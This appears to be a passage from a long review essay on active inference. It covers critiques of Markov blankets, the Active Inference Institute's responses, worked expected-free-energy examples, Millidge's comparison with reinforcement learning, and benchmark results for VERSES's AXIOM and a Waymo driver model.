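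Memory is a case where the leak isn't small. In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Biehl imagine that a friend hands you a phone number on a piece of paper. You memorize it and put the paper in a box. The number is now in your head and in the box, but not in your current sensations or movements, so these don't separate you from the world in the way the formula requires. They suggest conditioning on the whole history of sensation and action instead. This also works for the one-way chain, because everything *i* has ever received from *e* came through *b*. It seems a good repair, though such a history is a less familiar kind of boundary than skin.

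Among the philosophers and biologists who study how organisms produce themselves, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer accuse several supporters of confusing a Markov blanket with the process by which a living system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. In their commentary, Keisuke Suzuki, Katsunori Miyahara and Kengo Miyazono argue that a cell builds its own membrane and swims towards glucose to keep that membrane intact, whereas active inference starts with a blanket already in place. A related difficulty is that a flame or an organism constantly replaces its material, so no fixed list of particles can be its boundary for long.

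Jeff Beck, a computational neuroscientist, and Ramstead published a method in 2025 that deals with this last difficulty. Their algorithm tracks many small elements over time and labels each one, moment by moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change, so the boundary can move through the material. In simulations, the algorithm identified the burning region of a fuse and the parts of a cell. This is a clear improvement on choosing eight particles in advance. However, the model assumes that an object interacts with its environment only through a boundary, so the algorithm finds the best place for a blanket without testing whether one exists. Such a test would have to check whether a model without that assumption fits the data better. The method also doesn't explain how a cell makes a boundary, so it doesn't answer Suzuki and his colleagues' objection.

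### What the Institute's participants have said

The Active Inference Lab discussed a draft of the article with Bruineberg and colleagues, who thank the Lab in their acknowledgments. The Institute does not appear to have published its own reply. The closest to one is the commentary by Friston, who was one of its advisers at the time. Ramstead also wrote a commentary, but it came out before he joined the advisory board.

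Friedman has discussed the general question several times, including in a podcast conversation with Andrea Hiott, *From Ants to Active Inference with Daniel Ari Friedman*, which covers models and "maps" in research. He was more specific in the Active Inference Institute's *ActInf Livestream #035* (2022), on a paper about whether the brain is made of modules. He said that scientists use models much as people use maps of territories. If the price of Bitcoin regularly rises before the price of oil, a statistical model may draw an arrow from one to the other, but that doesn't mean that one caused the other. This is very close to Bruineberg's point about Pearl blankets. Earlier in the same discussion, his co-presenter Bleu Knight said that encapsulating something, drawing a boundary around it and putting a Markov blanket on it were all "conflated in my mind", and that she didn't know whether they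 could be separated. The literature also conflates these ideas.

In the Active Inference Institute's *ActInf Livestream #036* (2022), recorded nine days later, the discussion slides from the technical sense of a blanket to a physical one. Friedman introduced the blanket "in its more narrow technical sense", as a set of variables that makes two other sets conditionally independent. Knight then compared it to her skin, as a barrier between her and the world, and Friedman agreed. The comparison is probably harmless as a first explanation for beginners. But skin is a barrier whether or not anyone models it, and a learner who stops at the comparison will come away thinking of a Markov blanket as a Friston blanket. Later in the session, Friedman distinguished a narrow reading of active inference, with few or no philosophical commitments, from a stronger one on which it captures the actual dynamics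 of a system. The Institute's 2024 description of everything from particles to ecosystems as agents goes well beyond the narrow reading.

The Institute's ontology is the obvious place to fix this. Separate entries for Pearl and Friston blankets would help, especially if the Friston entry included a prompt for modellers to state which variables they chose and how they checked for independence.

Participants have engaged more directly with a second critique. In *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021), Vicente Raja and colleagues argue that the principle's generality comes from a trick. Once a theorist draws a blanket around something, the inside can be called a model and the outside a hidden cause, and Bayesian inference seems to apply to anything. They add that active inference takes successful perception and action for granted when it should explain them. According to the Institute's podcast, Active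 Inference Insights, the published replies included commentaries by Friston, by Ramstead, and by Albarracin with a co-author. Raja and Beck appeared together on the podcast in February 2024, a year before Beck and Ramstead published their method for finding moving blankets.

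## Does active inference help to build AI?

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) argue that AI should grow as they think intelligence grows in nature, by joining many modest intelligences into larger ones, instead of merely adding "more data, parameters, or layers" to a neural network. They call active inference "uniquely suited" to this. Every author listed the VERSES laboratory as an affiliation, including Mahault Albarracin and Beren Millidge, though Millidge's own verdict on the field is mostly negative.

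As of December 2026, the leading AI systems are large neural networks rather than active inference agents. Most are language models that developers train on enormous amounts of data and refine with reinforcement learning. Their lead doesn't prove that active inference is the worse idea, because far more money and computing power has gone into neural networks, and the white paper describes a programme for a decade or more. But it also gives a reason to expect better agents before then, namely that an active inference agent balances curiosity against its goals by minimizing a single quantity, expected free energy.

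### An agent that checks before it bets

Expected free energy is a score for a plan, and lower is better:

G = −E[ln p(o)] − E[information gain]

Here *p(o)* is the probability the agent would prefer an observation to have, which may differ from how likely the observation is. The first term measures how far the plan's likely outcomes differ from those preferences. The second measures how much the agent expects the outcomes to change its beliefs about hidden causes.

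Suppose that in each round of a game the agent can either bet on a coin flip or skip the bet and look at a cue, which reveals how the next round's flip will land. Its preferred probabilities are 0.6 for winning, 0.1 for losing and 0.15 for each of the cue's two signals. A bet made now wins half the time and teaches the agent nothing about the next round, so it scores 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.41. Looking at the cue has a mismatch of −ln 0.15 = 1.90, but it reveals which of two equally likely results will come next, and this provides ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information. Its score is therefore 1.90 − 0.69 = 1.20 (before rounding), and the agent checks the cue first because that score is lower.

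Suppose a reinforcement learner's reward is the logarithm of the same preferred probabilities, plus a bonus equal to the information it gains. Its expected reward is −1.41 for the bet and −1.20 for the cue. It picks the higher value, so it also checks the cue. The two agents will rank every plan the same way because minimizing G is equivalent to maximizing −G.

The learner may not need the bonus if it looks two rounds ahead, because the cue followed by a certain win has a total mismatch of 1.90 + 0.51 = 2.41, against 2.81 for two blind bets. The bonus matters more when an agent can't plan far enough ahead to see how it would use the information.

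Friston and colleagues write that intelligence balances curiosity against reward "in an optimal fashion", but the balance depends on numbers that the modeller chose. If the preferred probability of winning is 0.8 and that of each signal from the cue is only 0.05, betting scores 1.26 and checking the cue scores 2.30. The agent picks the lower score, so it bets without checking the cue.

### What Millidge concluded

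Millidge began his doctorate excited about active inference and set out to scale it up. The models of the time mostly stored their probabilities in tables, which limited them to small grid worlds. He replaced the tables with neural networks, and his agents performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning. Looking back in 2024, he thought the project had been misguided in one respect, because an agent's ability to scale depends on how flexible its generative model is, and that flexibility had come from the neural networks.

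He then compared the two approaches and found little difference between them. Researchers can derive both by treating the choice of an action as a problem of Bayesian inference, with slightly different ways of writing reward into the model. One could even call reinforcement learning a special case of active inference. That may interest theorists, but it doesn't help engineers, who can move algorithms from one approach to the other and get much the same results.

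Later work is consistent with this. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a growing number of experiments in which active inference solves standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as classical algorithms. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) rewrote expected free energy as a Bellman equation, the recursive formula central to reinforcement learning, and solved it with a textbook method from that field.

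Curiosity is the remaining area where active inference might have an advantage. Supporters say that the information term in expected free energy follows from first principles, while reinforcement learning researchers add exploration bonuses by hand. Millidge tried to derive expected free energy from a standard Bayesian treatment and couldn't. He judged the published derivations to be either wrong or circular, because they largely assumed their conclusion.

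His own explanation distinguishes two kinds of goal. An agent with an evidence objective seeks outcomes that score well on average, which is ordinary reward-seeking. An agent with a divergence objective tries to make the whole spread of its outcomes match a preferred spread, which produces a drive for information. But the divergence objective doesn't reproduce expected free energy exactly. In the betting game with the original preferences, the divergence between actual and preferred outcomes is 0.71 for the bet and 1.20 for the cue, so an agent minimizing divergence bets. The objective rewards varied outcomes even when the variety comes only from a random coin flip. Two reasonable Bayesian objectives therefore lead to opposite actions, and an engineer still has to choose between them.

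One serious attempt at a better derivation, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026), presents planning with expected free energy as a case of minimizing variational free energy. Whether this answers Millidge depends on what goes into the generative model. If the modeller has to add a prior that favours informative plans, curiosity is still an assumption, though a more explicit one.

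Millidge does find parts of the field useful. He thinks its structured models work well in small discrete settings and give researchers a good language for describing behaviour. He also praises attempts to scale Bayesian alternatives to standard neural network training, since one may eventually work. He knows the literature best up to about 2021, so he could have missed a later success.

He sees some promise in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Many of the feared failures involve a system that is too sure of its goal and pursues it to an extreme. A Bayesian system could instead keep track of its uncertainty about the goal, or aim for a range of acceptable outcomes rather than the single highest-scoring one. This is sensible, but reinforcement learners can do it too. Someone also has to specify the uncertainty well, and being uncertain doesn't make an agent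 much safer if all the goals it considers are wrong.

### AXIOM

The best evidence against Millidge's pessimism is AXIOM, a game-playing system that VERSES released in 2025. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (*AXIOM*, 2025) built it without neural networks. It sorts the pixels of each frame into objects and classifies the objects by colour and shape. It describes each object's movement with one of a small set of simple patterns, such as falling or sliding. It also learns which events, such as collisions, change an object's pattern or bring a reward. When nothing in the model fits a new observation, it adds a component. It chooses actions by simulating many possible futures and following the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

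Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple arcade-style games against two strong reinforcement learners. BBF learns directly from experience, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains on play simulated with that model. Each system had only 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table gives total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows results for a version of AXIOM without the information term.

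| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

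AXIOM leads by a wide margin in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters against DreamerV3's 420 million, and it updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 221 for DreamerV3. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat both rivals in every game, but by their own scores it did worse than either rival in Cross and Drive.

The same team designed the games, using single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths, which match AXIOM's built-in assumptions. The reinforcement learners had to discover such regularities for themselves, and they improved when given more than 10,000 steps. So the result shows that good prior knowledge about objects makes learning much faster. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered this knowledge themselves, and name Atari games and Minecraft as future work.

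The last column weakens the white paper's argument, because AXIOM's advantage in this test clearly didn't come from curiosity. AXIOM scored higher without the information term in eight of the ten games, though mostly by margins within the ordinary variation between runs. Without that term, it also beat both rivals on average in nine games. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity led the agent into situations that were informative but lowered its score. Curiosity did seem to help in Bounce, and it might help in games where rewards are harder to find.

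Some of AXIOM's performance came from Bayesian methods. AXIOM regularly merges similar components of its model, so after a ball has hit the floor in a few places, it can infer that hitting the floor anywhere is bad. When the researchers switched merging off, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. This supports Millidge's hope for structured Bayesian models more than it supports expected free energy. The model could also help with safety, because a person can inspect it and see where on the screen the agent expects to lose points. Nobody knows whether that would still be possible in a model large enough for harder tasks.

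VERSES advertised the result as "+60% better gameplay" than DreamerV3 and said an independent laboratory had validated it. That validation is a report by Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), *Verses' AXIOM*. Deshpande and Chauhan worked for the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. The three reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on the same ten games and got scores similar to the published ones, with DreamerV3 ahead in Cross, Drive and Impact. This is decent evidence that the published scores are real, but it can't show how AXIOM would do on games chosen by someone else. No outside group appears to have published such a test.

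VERSES also reports, on its *Active Inference Research* page, that its robotics system outperformed other systems without any pre-training on a benchmark VERSES didn't design, Meta's simulated household environment Habitat. If that holds up, it may be a better sign than AXIOM. VERSES won't follow up either result, since it gave up AI research in June 2026.

### Curiosity in other tests

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared active inference with a rival, the maximum occupancy principle, which Moreno-Bote helped to develop. Under that principle, an agent tries to keep as many future paths open as it can. They tested agents on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners that filled and emptied at random. An agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it, and it died if it ran out of energy.

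The active inference agent tended to settle beside one food source, where it could eat and keep its information up to date. As the researchers raised a setting that controlled how strictly it followed its best plan, the agent lived longer and explored less. At a setting where the two kinds of agent lived about equally long, the maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

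Whether this result counts against active inference depends on what the agent is for. The maximum occupancy principle rewards something close to roaming, and an animal that has found a reliable meal may be wise to stay put. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also expect active inference agents to explore more in worlds where there is more to learn. They didn't include a reinforcement learner with an ordinary reward, so the experiment doesn't directly test Millidge's claim. It does show that an information term doesn't guarantee wide exploration.

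In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), an active inference agent learned where to place masses to bend a beam as far as possible. Another agent, which learned as it went but never sought information, could at first match or outperform it, because the environment was simple and random exploration was often enough. Most published tests use environments about as simple as this one. The title of *JAXbounce*, a Pong-like benchmark from October 2026, includes the phrase "beyond low dimensional environments", which suggests that the field has only recently begun to move beyond them.

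### Robots and drivers

De Vries, an electrical engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes a more modest case than the white paper. He accepts that language models rival or exceed human experts at tasks such as writing code. Robots lag far behind, and he writes that a team of toddlers would probably beat the world champions of humanoid robot football. He argues that active inference may be most useful for robots.

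De Vries proposes building the agent as a network of small local calculations that pass messages to each other whenever new data arrives. A robot could interrupt the process when it has to act at once, and accept a rougher answer when its battery is low. Conventional systems often need separate designs for perception, planning and control, so a single mechanism for all three would be attractive. He illustrates the idea with an imagined football team, but says he offers no benchmark comparisons. The comparison with toddlers shows that current robots are bad at football, but it isn't evidence that active inference robots would be better.

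The most impressive recent application simulates human drivers but doesn't drive cars itself. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, a study by Waymo and Delft University of Technology, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) modelled how people react when a crash is imminent. They tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency and then tested it on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. A machine-learned model tested on one of the first two kinds of emergency matched human behaviour poorly.

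Waymo (2026) uses the model to judge whether its self-driving system avoids crashes as well as a careful and competent human would. Friston praised the work as what active inference was built for, "to equip autonomous artefacts with situational awareness". But the model is meant to behave like a person, mistakes included. When an oncoming car veered straight at the driver, most people in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed 82.3% of the time. When it could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed 51.6% of the time. Schumann and colleagues kept the more limited planner because it was more human, though an engineer building a car would choose the one that crashed less.

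They also tried removing the information term, which made no significant difference except to reaction times behind a braking car. They note that the model without this term resembles model predictive control, a standard engineering method. A driver can do little in the last seconds before a crash to learn what the other driver intends, so these scenarios were a poor test of the term's benefits. The term did matter in scenes where something blocked the driver's view. The study is good evidence that active inference can describe skilled human behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether active inference produces better machines.

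### The Institute's answer

The Institute has responded mainly by teaching people to build things. It has taught RxInfer, a software package for Bayesian inference from de Vries's laboratory, and it runs the textbook group for engineers. This is worthwhile if active inference turns out to be useful, but teaching it can't establish that.

Daniel Friedman's research models are deliberately small. In 2021 he and several colleagues, including Friston and Ramstead, simulated ants foraging in a T-shaped maze. They presented the model as an illustration that active inference could reproduce basic colony behaviour, such as forming a trail once an ant has found food, and as a starting point for larger models. They didn't test it against other foraging algorithms. Of the Institute's own projects, only the students' 2025 science-fair agent seems to have been tested against a reinforcement learner.

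Albarracin's alignment consortium could eventually produce evidence about safety, but no comparison with other approaches to alignment has come out of it so far.

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) concede much of Millidge's case. Both give the Institute as an affiliation. They accept that active inference is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning under certain assumptions, and that writing out an agent's beliefs and preferences can take more computation than learning directly what to do. They also consider it an open question whether active inference is efficient on large problems. Gardner and Baulin mention supporters' claims that it needs less data and is closer to biology, but don't endorse them. They suggest that AI researchers should rely less on the idea of an agent.
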